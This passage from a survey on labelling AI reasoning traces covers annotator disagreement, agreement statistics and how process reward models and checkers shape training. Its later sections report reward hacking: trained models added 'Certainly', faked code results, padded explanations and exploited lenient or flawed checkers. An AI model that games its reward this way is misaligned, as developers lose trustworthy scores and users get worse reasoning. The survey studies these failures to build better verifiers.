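Lucky answers are probably more common in other fields than two in 237. A physics question with an exact numerical answer is hard to get right by luck, but a question such as whether a tenant gave notice in time has only two possible answers. The civil procedure study used multiple-choice questions and had a label for right conclusions drawn from false premises. It found clearly more right answers than error-free chains of reasoning, but many of the errors may have been in steps that the conclusion did not depend on.

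Experts can also usually establish that a claim in physics is false, which is often not possible in the other fields. In a trace about a fair sentence or a moral choice, the faulty step may give a real reason too much weight, and the opposite conclusion may be defensible, so a mismatch with the answer key does not prove that the trace contains an error. The study had only 24 traces with hidden errors, and just two of those reached the right answer by luck, so it cannot show, for any field, how well checkers detect arguments that succeed by luck.

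Another test resembles the two-round method for medical annotators. The checkers gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the true answer and could revise. They located the exact first error in 41.8 per cent of the faulty traces, compared with 26.1 per cent without the answer and 37.9 per cent when they had it from the start. Seeing the answer also led them to withdraw many false alarms. But when a trace had a right answer but a hidden error, they withdrew correct flags about 19 percentage points more often than when the researchers only asked them to reconsider. This is another argument for keeping the labels from both rounds, and for requiring a reason for each withdrawal other than that the answer was right.

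## When qualified annotators disagree

In the physics pilot, pairs of annotators who read the same trace identified the same first error less than half the time. Anyone using such labels has to know why they differ. If one annotator misread a line, that label is a mistake and should be removed. If both labels are defensible, a case researchers call label variation, deleting one makes the question look more settled than it is.

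### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose notice is due by 1 May, and a trace contains this step:

> The tenant emailed the landlord on 28 April, hoping to leave on 30 June, so the tenant gave notice in time.

Two annotators could label it differently for at least five reasons:

| Source | How the annotators differ | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One misreads 28 April as 28 May | A second look at the label |
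| Unclear instructions | The guide does not say whether leaving out the email's arrival counts as an error | A rule in the guide |
| Reading of the text | One takes "hoping to leave" as a decision, the other as a wish | The email itself, if the file contains it |
| Background knowledge | Only one knows that the law there requires notice on paper | Telling both of them the rule |
| Standard | One asks whether the claim is more likely than not, the other wants clear proof | A stated standard of proof |

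The annotator who doesn't know the rule about paper has given the wrong label, though not through carelessness, and will probably change it when told the rule. But annotators who differ in their reading or their standards may still disagree no matter how much information they are given.

All five disagreements look the same in a spreadsheet, with one "correct" label and one "incorrect" label. Telling them apart requires asking the annotators for their reasons.

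### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the procedure in *VARIERR NLI* around disagreement between annotators. Their annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). This task is close to judging whether the evidence supports a reasoning step.

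Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it now rejects their own explanation. Otherwise the label stays, so a pair can keep two or three labels.

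One premise is that newspaper preprints, a kind of advertising insert, might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5.

| First-round label | Explanation, in short | Its author in round two | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejects it | All reject it |
| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Accepts it | All accept it |
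| Neutral | The text gives no maximum | Accepts it | All accept it |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejects it | Two accept it, one rejects it |

The procedure's rule counts both "entailment" and "contradiction" as errors and keeps only "neutral". A majority vote of the other annotators would have kept "contradiction" too. The annotator who chose it seems to have been right to withdraw it, because "as low as" sets a minimum and allows higher prices. One of the two people who accepted it had chosen "neutral" in the first round, and may have thought the explanation made some sense without believing the label was right.

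Other mistakes were more obvious. One annotator had explained a label for a premise about Jesuits in Asia by saying that "the speaker" does not understand, although neither sentence mentions a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote that explanation, rejected it.

The 500 pairs had 878 distinct labels after the first round. Annotators then rejected 129 of the labels they had given, which left an average of 1.5 per pair. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and it reached 0.69 when the other annotators' votes decided which explanations to keep. Low initial agreement was to be expected, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The rise does not show that the remaining labels are right, since removing labels with little support nearly always increases agreement.

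The procedure finds only mistakes that the annotators who made them can recognise. Someone who misunderstands what "neutral" means will approve the same bad explanation twice. An annotator who sees that three colleagues disagree may also abandon a good label. The second round was fairly quick, though, taking each annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether the errors could be found without going back to the annotators who had given the labels. They ranked the labels by how suspicious they looked and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if all the errors come first and was 14.7 for a random order. Ranking by how many of the other three annotators approved a label scored 46.5. Ranking by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen it scored 32.5, so a few trained people who read explanations were more useful than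 a large crowd that voted without them. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, scored 31.3. It is now an old model, and *EVADE* (2025) has language models write the explanations as well as check them.

### Experts who still disagree about fallacies

Labeling fallacies is harder because annotators have to judge whole arguments in ordinary language. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) collects agreement figures from earlier work. Annotators who only had to spot ad hominem attacks reached a kappa of 0.79, and those who looked for one of eight fallacies at a time reached about 0.52. For propaganda techniques in news articles, annotators had to find the passage as well as name the technique. Their agreement, measured by gamma, which is used for passages that annotators mark out themselves, was 0.26 before they reconciled their labels and 0.60 afterwards.

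Most earlier researchers had settled on one label per passage. Helwe and colleagues thought this was a mistake, and gave the example of someone who argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. One annotator may call this false causality, because the first win does not cause the second. Another may call it causal oversimplification, because an earlier win does help a candidate but is only one factor. Both labels are reasonable, so a model should not lose points for giving either one.

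Annotators also disagree when they infer different unstated meanings or have different background knowledge. In "Are you for America? Vote for me", some readers see an implied threat that anyone else is against America, and others don't. The warning "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" seems sensible to some people, but those who know that contaminated surfaces do not spread the disease see it as an appeal to fear.

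In MAFALDA, a passage can have several acceptable labels, and any of them counts as correct. If one of them is "no fallacy", marking the passage is optional. The researchers discussed every passage in 200 texts and kept the alternative labels when they could not agree on one.

When four other people labelled 20 of the texts, they scored 0.75 out of 1 on average for recognising that there was a fallacy, but only 0.19 for finding the passage and naming the type. They matched MAFALDA's answer key better than they matched one another, perhaps partly because the key accepts several answers. The definition of a fallacy probably added to the disagreement. Helwe and colleagues define it as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. That would include nearly every sound diagnosis, so annotators have to decide for themselves which of these arguments to mark.

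Long discussion does not remove the disagreement. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts looked for 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. In each of five rounds, they labelled the posts separately, discussed every difference, corrected the labels that came from errors or lapses of attention, and left the others unchanged. They also updated the guidelines and their earlier labels. The work took about 380 person-hours.

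At the end, gamma was 0.62 for finding the passages and 0.54 for naming the fallacies. The experts agreed most on "doubt" and "slogan" (both 0.71) and least on "cherry picking" (0.34). To recognise cherry picking, a reader has to know what evidence the writer left out, which the post does not show. Discussion changed fewer labels in later rounds. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that the experts became harder to persuade as they understood the fallacies better. If so, some of their early agreement may have come from one of them giving in too easily.

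For *COCOLOFA*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) asked crowd workers to write comments on news articles with help from GPT-4, and told most of them to commit a particular fallacy. Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled 237 of the comments. Their kappa averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.21 for "hasty generalisation" to 0.74 for "appeal to worse problems". Most of their disputes were about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, rather than which one.

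One comment on abortion law argued that lawmakers should follow the majority, because that is what democracy is about. Both experts recognised this as an appeal to authority, but one labelled it a fallacy and the other thought the writer was legitimately explaining what democracy means. Definitions were also a problem, because some datasets use "appeal to authority" only for citing a false authority, while others also use it for citing a real one without further evidence.

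Yeh and colleagues recommend giving annotators clearer instructions, letting them choose several labels, and asking for a reason for each one. The reasons would have been the most useful for the comment about democracy, since a second label would not have shown what the experts disagreed about.

The language models in these studies, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But confusing an argument's pattern with a verdict on it is still a problem. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), an automatic classifier flagged 30 of 53 arguments that human annotators had confirmed as valid in a CoCoLoFA-based test.

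### How 87 per cent agreement can mean a kappa of 0.42

Agreement figures are easy to misread when errors are rare. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had a language model work out logical and arithmetical expressions such as "not (true or false)". Four of the researchers labelled about 700 of its steps as correct or incorrect, with at least two people on each step. They agreed on 87.3 per cent of the steps, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.42.

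Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.873 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.453 / 0.58, or about 0.78.

Two people who labelled steps at random, but marked as many wrong as these annotators did, would have agreed 78 per cent of the time. The annotators' agreement was about nine percentage points higher than that, out of a possible 22.

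Chance agreement can reach 0.78 only if one label is much more common than the other. If both annotators marked the same share of steps as wrong, that share was about one in eight (0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 0.78). The researchers had added extra wrong steps to this sample. In their full datasets, only 0.2 per cent of the logic steps and 1.2 per cent of the arithmetic steps were wrong.

If the four people had been a single pair, each would have marked about 88 of the 700 steps wrong. They would have agreed that 43 steps were wrong and split on 89 others, so when one found an error, the other found it only about half the time. Most of the 87.3 per cent agreement comes from steps that both thought were fine. If each had marked half the steps wrong, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.75.

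Zhao and colleagues point out that kappa can understate agreement when labels are this unbalanced, and report both figures. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* has the same problem and reports Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls much less when one label is rare. Under the assumptions above, AC1 for the logic and arithmetic steps would be about 0.84, twice the kappa. Neither is the true level of agreement, so the choice of measure depends on the purpose. The percentage is enough to estimate how often a random label would change with a different annotator. For collecting errors, kappa is more useful, and the rate at which annotators agreed on the errors themselves is more useful still.

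Annotators disagreed even about expressions as simple as "not (true or false)", and the vast majority of the disputes concerned steps that came after a first error. In one trace, the model drops a pair of brackets in its second step and then correctly evaluates the altered expression. A line in the guide about steps that build on a mistake might have settled how to label the later steps. Zhao and colleagues instead deleted everything after the first wrong step.

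### The same field, very different figures

Annotators can agree much better on text that has nothing to do with formal logic. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) asked whether the documents given to the model support each step of its trace. According to one document, almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas, but according to a model's step, every advance does. An annotator only has to compare two sentences to see the mistake.

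Four annotators worked in pairs on 437 traces. They reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful to the documents and 0.75 on the type of error. The researchers had chosen these traces because three language models disagreed about them, so people can agree on cases where models do not. Between 29 and 49 per cent of the steps contained errors, depending on the source of the questions, so the labels did not have the imbalance that lowered kappa for the logic steps.

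In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) had three people classify each sentence in model-written solutions to logic puzzles, for instance as a sound step, a flawed inference or a right conclusion from a wrong premise. Each pair agreed on 89 to 93 per cent of the sentences, but that is hard to judge without a kappa or the share of each label. The annotators had instructions to mark an error when they were unsure and the reasoning seemed questionable or poorly justified.

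Such a rule probably raises agreement, because two annotators who both doubt a step will both mark it wrong, where they might otherwise have split. But the dataset then includes steps marked wrong that annotators only doubted. The physics study instead let plausible but unsupported claims pass, so the same trace could easily have fewer errors under its rule.

The table sets these results beside those from the four fields, with the highest chance-corrected figures first:

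| Field | Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | LEGIT | Whether an answer covers a court's issues and decides them as the court did | Alpha 0.87 |
| Law | Mishra and colleagues | What kind of error a step contains, with the textbook's answer at hand | Kappa 0.82 |
| Supplied documents | Pham and colleagues | Whether the documents support a step | Kappa 0.82 |
| Ethics | MoReBench | Whether a response meets a given criterion | Kappa 0.75 |
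| Medicine | MedPRMBench | Whether a step is wrong, with a proposed label in view | Kappa 0.69 (84.7%) |
| Fallacies | Yeh and colleagues | Whether a comment contains a given fallacy | Kappa 0.47 |
| Medicine | Marx and colleagues | Whether someone missed a chance to diagnose | Kappa 0.43 (86.2%) |
| Logic and arithmetic | Zhao and colleagues | Whether a step is correct | Kappa 0.42 (87.3%) |
| Medicine | DDX-TRACE | Whether a diagnostic step is essential, optional or unnecessary | Kappa 0.36 (75.2%) |
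| Law | *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* | Whether a passage relies on a legal provision without citing it | Kappa 0.33 |
| Medicine | Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues | Which cognitive biases a doctor showed | Kappa 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Puzzles | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | What kind of step or error a sentence is | 89–93%, no kappa |
| Physics | Yeadon and colleagues | Whether a trace contains an error | 85.9%, no kappa |
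| Physics | Yeadon and colleagues | Which step contains the first error | 43.4%, no kappa |

The field alone does not explain how well annotators agree. Law appears near both the top and the bottom of the table, and agreement in medicine ranges from 0.69 to almost zero. The philosophers who applied MoReBench's criteria agreed better than the researchers who checked elementary logic.

The question annotators were asked explains more of the pattern. In the top five rows, they compared a text with something already written down, such as a court's decision, a document or a proposed label. In most of the lower rows, they had to set the standard themselves, for example by deciding how much testing is enough. The logic steps are an exception, because their low kappa comes from rare errors and a missing rule.

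Comparisons within a single study are better evidence than comparisons across studies, because the people and the material stay the same. In the *PRO-Step* audit, for example, agreement nearly vanished when the question was whether a step added useful information. The physics annotators agreed about half as often on where an error was as on whether there was one, partly because a trace has many steps to choose from, while a yes-or-no question has only two answers.

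The question annotators are asked only partly explains the high agreement figures. Several of these figures, including those for LEGIT and MedPRMBench, come from studies that first removed material likely to cause disputes. Pham and colleagues filtered out more than half of the exam questions in their two logic datasets because answering them required more than the supplied passage. Agreement on the remaining material is weak evidence of how often annotators would agree on what was removed.

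### What each remedy does to a disagreement

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), a study of how emotional wording affects people's ability to spot fallacies, uses the label that at least two of three annotators chose. This works well against careless mistakes. If each annotator independently mislabels one step in ten, the majority of three will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent of steps. But voting doesn't help when annotators apply different standards. A panel of two utilitarians and a Kantian would approve Nina's false promise to the donor, and replacing one utilitarian with a second Kantian would reverse the verdict.

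In adjudication, another person settles the disagreement. Pham and colleagues gave disputed steps to a fifth annotator, who talked to both sides before choosing a label. This makes sense when everyone can check the same document and one side has overlooked a sentence. But when annotators disagree about how much weight a reason deserves, the adjudicator is just another qualified person with an opinion, and that opinion affects labels throughout the dataset.

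Discussion is a good way to find careless mistakes and gaps in the guide, but it means the labels are no longer independent. Agreement measured afterwards therefore cannot show how well a new pair of experts would agree. Ramponi and colleagues measured agreement before and after discussion in each round, and the gap narrowed over time as their two experts learned to label alike. A third expert who had missed the discussions might not have labelled the same way.

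Asking annotators narrower questions prevents disagreements but doesn't resolve them. For example, "Is this a good diagnostic step?" can become "Did the record at this point contain a finding that called for another test?" As with MoReBench's criteria, annotators can then agree on the narrow question but leave the one that matters unanswered.

The last option is to keep every annotator's label. Anyone who needs a single answer can still take the majority later, but can't recover the individual labels if only the majority was saved. The individual labels can also reveal patterns in how people disagree. In *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how particular people would judge arguments, for example whether a premise justifies a conclusion. On that question, models that learned which annotators judge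 alike beat a model trained on majority labels by up to 18 points, which suggests that the disagreements were not all random slips.

### Does keeping every label preserve ignorance?

Suppose ten doctors label a step that recommends a high dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone who takes warfarin. Seven mark it wrong, and three mark it correct because they have forgotten that the combination can cause serious bleeding. A dataset that records "70 per cent wrong" makes a dangerous mistake look like a reasonable minority view, and a model that learns to reproduce the split would approve the step three times in ten.

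*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, uses the first-round labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, including labels that the same annotators later rejected. A model that reproduced the full spread of answers would therefore also reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

A single label does not get rid of ignorance either. If seven of the ten doctors had forgotten about the bleeding, a majority vote would have marked the step correct and hidden the three objections. With all ten labels, someone can notice the three dissenters and ask what they know. This supports storing the votes, but it is a weak argument for training a model to imitate them.

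Some slips can be detected from the votes alone. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated premises, singles out votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, because these are the most likely to be inconsistent. An annotator who normally sees a missing premise in a certain kind of argument, and suddenly doesn't, may have stopped paying attention. The method would not catch the three doctors, because someone who has never learned about the interaction will approve the combination every time and so look consistent. The results of Heinisch and colleagues have the same limit, since a model can learn a person's misconceptions as easily as their principles.

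Asking annotators for their reasons, then telling them what they were missing, helps show whether they disagree out of ignorance or on principle. If the three doctors read about the bleeding risk and label the step again, they will almost certainly change their minds, and the dataset's creators can mark the first labels as errors. The utilitarian and the Kantian will probably keep their labels even after reading everything there is to know about Nina's clinic.

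## What the labels do when they train or select a model

A dataset can keep every annotator's label, but a developer who uses the labels to train or select a model eventually needs one number for each trace. To get that number, the developer has to decide how much a single bad step should count, including one that the writer later corrected.

### From step scores to one score

Developers combine a process reward model's step scores by taking the lowest, multiplying them, averaging them, or using only the last. The table applies each method to three traces of five steps, with invented scores:

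| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one mistake, corrected at the next step | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| B: no mistake, but every step slightly doubtful | 0.80 five times | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: a mistake that the conclusion relies on | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Using the minimum assumes that a trace is only as good as its worst step. A and C get the same score, and a wrong date that nothing depends on would lower the score just as much. Multiplying the scores treats them as independent probabilities that each step is correct, so many small doubts together also lower the result, as in B.

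The average lets good steps make up for a bad one. A trace with 19 steps at 0.95 and one fatal step at 0.10 would have an average of 0.91, higher than B's. Using only the last score leaves out everything before the conclusion. That works well for A and C, but it can also give a top score to a conclusion that is right by luck.

How well the last step's score works depends on the labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that it worked poorly for reward models trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those trained on labels derived from final answers. This makes sense because the latter predict at every step whether the answer will be right, and by the last step the answer is part of their input.

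When a reward model is used to pick answers, the method of combining its step scores often matters little. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a reward model picked from 16 solutions written by a small model. It chose a right answer 60.3 per cent of the time using the minimum step score, 60.1 using the product, 58.6 using the last score and 57.8 using the average. Developers still use more than one method. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for models that produce other kinds of score.

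If every step has to pass, a checker's small mistakes add up. Suppose it flags 5 per cent of sound steps as wrong, each independently of the others. A trace with no mistakes then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, if it has ten steps, and 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, if it has thirty. To pass 90 per cent of sound thirty-step traces, the checker could flag only about one sound step in 285. In practice, these errors probably cluster in certain traces, so more of the others would pass, but a long careful argument is still more likely to be rejected than a short one.

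### Reward models for many subjects

*VersaPRM* tested whether a process reward model could work outside mathematics. Its training data came from college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. One language model wrote the solutions, and a larger one, given the correct answers, labelled the steps. The dataset leaves out every step after the first bad one and contains 84,098 labelled traces.

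They checked 90 of the traces by hand and estimated that about 75 per cent of the whole set had correct labels. When they withheld the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling model, its agreement with the hand check on supposedly faultless traces fell from 83 to 7 per cent. Because they removed both at once, the effect of withholding the answer alone is unknown, but some of the step labels may reflect whether the final answer was right rather than whether the step was.

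They then used the reward model to weight votes. A model wrote 16 solutions to each test question, and each solution voted for its answer with a weight equal to its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Subject | Unweighted vote | Weighted by a mathematics reward model | Weighted by *VersaPRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
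| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Health | 63.4 | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.7 |

The variety of subjects seems to have helped. A version trained on a random mix of them did better than one trained on the same amount of data from mathematics alone, even on mathematics questions. Adding traces with deliberately inserted errors did not significantly improve performance.

### Judging the whole trace or each step

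Lee and colleagues used the same 14 subjects to compare four kinds of reward model. Two only output scores, while the other two, called generative, first write out an assessment and then give a verdict. In each pair, one model judges the whole trace and the other judges it step by step. Each had to pick the best of 16 solutions:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reward model | 57.2% |
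| Whole trace, score only | 65.4% |
| Step by step, score only | 65.6% |
| Whole trace, written assessment | 70.0% |
| Step by step, written assessment | 64.3% |

The generative model that judged whole traces was also the most reliable across subjects and across the models that wrote the solutions. On separate medical and legal exam questions, both generative models clearly beat the other two. Of the two generative models, the whole-trace version did better on one model's solutions and about equally well on another's. In mathematics, however, the score-only model did better when it judged step by step, as earlier researchers had found.

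The first of Lee and colleagues' two explanations is that models write longer traces for harder questions, and some of these traces recover from a mistake. Process reward models usually learn from labels that stop at the first error, so they tend to reject such traces. In ProcessBench, 15.3 per cent of the traces contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, and the step-by-step models did especially badly on them.

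The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, the error of a step-by-step score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a whole-trace score need not grow at all. But the proof assumes that a right final step means all earlier steps were right, so it explains how scoring mistakes accumulate but doesn't cover traces that recover from a wrong step. The data on length are mixed. Across subjects, longer traces went with smaller gains for the generative step-by-step model (a correlation of −0.61), but length was almost unrelated to gains for the score-only one (−0.06).

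Their second explanation is label noise. When they flipped some of PRM800K's step labels at random, the score-only step model got much worse, but the generative one was affected little. The generative step model lost training data instead, because the researchers kept only written assessments that matched the step labels. This filter left examples for 28 per cent of the traces, compared with 51 per cent for the whole-trace model, and removed many long traces. However, when they relaxed the filter and kept 45.5 per cent, the generative step model's accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 64.8 per cent, so the filter can hardly be the main reason it fell behind.

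None of these results shows which model is best at finding faulty reasoning, because success meant picking a right answer. If a trace contains a false step but still ends correctly, the test counts it as a failure when a reward model rejects the trace because of that step, and gives full credit to a model that misses it.

The whole-trace models relied partly on the reasoning, since they did much worse when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other traces. This does not show that they can locate an error. Zhang and colleagues compared reward models for mathematics and found that some process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, so these models were mostly judging the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing such models on finding errors as well as on picking answers.

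### Random mistakes in the reward

A checker's mistakes can do more harm in training than in selection, because in training they change the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several traces for each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the traces that score above the group's average more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker makes random mistakes. Suppose it accepts 20 per cent of bad traces (the false-positive rate) and rejects 10 per cent of good ones (the false-negative rate). Good traces earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2. The difference is

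J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

In this analysis, a model learns more slowly as J falls toward 0, and learns nothing when J is 0. When J is below 0, as with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, bad traces receive more reward than good ones, so training makes the model worse.

A checker's errors also compound as traces get longer. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps and catches 80 per cent of real mistakes. A sound ten-step trace passes with probability 0.60, and one with a single mistake passes with probability 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or 0.13, so J, the difference between them, is 0.47. With thirty steps, the probabilities fall to 0.21 and 0.05, and J falls to 0.17.

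Models can still train well with a good deal of random noise in the labels. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs, grouped its attempts by question, and reversed the test results for entire groups at random. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of training without noise, and with 30 per cent it was within about two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 per cent, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40 per cent, performance dropped substantially.

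The formula for J assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the trace is good or bad. This assumption fails for a checker that approves every legal argument containing a statute number, and for one trained on labels from doctors who share a misconception. Such a checker may have a low overall error rate at first, but the model can learn to write exactly what the checker wrongly accepts.

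### Mistakes that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such mistakes into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly normal calculations. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an invented result.

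*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

In arithmetic, a program can check the answer but not the reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can check both. A set of rules allows or blocks an action on a computer system based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which features mattered and score the explanation exactly. The score falls if the explanation leaves out a relevant feature or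 adds an irrelevant one.

The researchers trained a small model with this exact checker and with several flawed ones, and used the exact checker to measure the true score each time. The model started at 0.731:

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs | The explanations improved |
| Lenient: only asks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | The model cited ever more features |
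| Answer only | 0.714 | Every attempt soon earned full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps taught nothing |
| Noisy: misreads each feature 5 per cent of the time | 0.821 | Slightly less improvement |
| Noisy: misreads each feature 15 per cent of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | The explanations got worse |
| Outdated: one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | Almost no harm |

The lenient checker could not detect padding, such as an explanation late in training that cited eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the first of the two runs, the lenient checker gave the model an average score of 0.940, although the true score had fallen to 0.667.

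The noisy and outdated checkers were strict, meaning that they scored explanations below their true value on average. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that strict checkers only weaken training, while lenient ones encourage models to exploit them. This slightly understates the harm from strict checkers, since the model trained with 15 per cent noise also ended below its starting point. But the noisy checker gave low scores, at 0.515 in the first run, which would have alerted a developer to a problem, while the lenient checker's scores gave no warning.

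In ten repeat runs with other settings, the lenient checker always produced a worse model than the exact checker, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The difference was much smaller than in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain why. They trained only models with up to about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Leniency does harm only if the model can find and use it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that ordinary, incomplete program tests did not make wrong programs more common during training. But this average result does not show that close to half of the reward these tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs.

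### Rubrics instead of step labels

Developers can also skip step labels and have a judge, usually another language model, check each trace against a rubric. For *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on a rubric of 15 criteria for medical reasoning. It covers whether the model asks a clear clinical question, finds relevant evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the decision. The judge checks each step against the criteria that apply at that point, and the result adds a small amount to the reward for a right answer.

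Across seven medical benchmarks, scoring each reasoning step against a rubric during training raised a very small model's accuracy from 41.0 per cent with answer-only training to 47.8 per cent, and a larger model's from 56.5 to 61.2 per cent. Giving the whole trace one rubric score brought almost no gain (41.5 and 56.8 per cent). First training the models on good example traces reduced the advantage of step-by-step rubric scores over answer-only training to 1.1 and 2.1 points.

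These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who used reward models to choose between finished solutions. Knowing which step deserves credit can help in training, even if judging whole traces works better for choosing a solution.

A judge may apply a rubric's criteria wrongly, or the rubric may omit something important. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge of medical rubrics wrongly accepted 10.3 per cent of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent, compared with a panel of stronger models. Although J was therefore about 0.83, the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges that did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 per cent of the prompts, so a better judge had not made up for what the rubric omitted.

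A rubric that gives points for mentioning the right things but takes none away for irrelevant ones has the same flaw as the lenient checker. The points for covering issues in the Korean court cases work this way. They may be harmless in a test, but a model trained on them could learn to list as many issues as possible. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that such rewards also penalise padding.

### Combining steps and answers, or leaving steps out

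Some developers give credit for reasoning steps only when the final answer is right, as GUIDER does with medical guidelines. This stops a model from earning points for polished reasoning towards a wrong answer, but the method needs an answer key, which many moral and strategic questions lack.

Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses step scores only when every attempt at a question has failed. When a process reward model supplied the whole reward, the model being trained exploited it, and in one case accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 per cent. The method avoided this problem, but it never scores the steps behind a right answer.

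*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) averages a score for the answer and a score for the steps. A trace that scores 0.95 for its answer and 0.15 for its steps gets 0.55, the same as one that scores 0.55 for both.

Another option is to leave out any step that qualified annotators dispute. This avoids teaching a model one side of a disagreement as if it were fact, but it removes some kinds of steps more than others. The filter that Lee and colleagues used had a different purpose but shows the danger, because dropping assessments that conflicted with the labels removed many of the longest traces. In law and ethics, leaving out disputed steps would mostly remove those that weigh reasons against each other, so the reward model would learn mainly about dates, quotations and arithmetic. Also, when a trace's score is the minimum or product of its step scores,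 a step without a score counts as if it were perfect.

| Design | Faults it leaves unseen |
|---|---|
| Step labels up to the first error | Later mistakes, and omissions that no step records |
| Rubric | Any fault that no criterion describes, and padding if nothing penalises it |
| Process credit only with a right answer | Differences between good and bad reasoning when the answer is wrong |
| Step scores only when every attempt fails | Bad steps behind right answers |
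| Abstaining on disputed steps | Real mistakes among the disputed steps |

Step labels work better for faults that occur at a specific point in the text and that annotators can identify independently, such as a wrong notice period. Rubrics work better for things a trace must contain, such as a check for drug interactions, because an expert can list these in advance. A developer can use both, relying on the rubric to catch omissions that the step labels miss.

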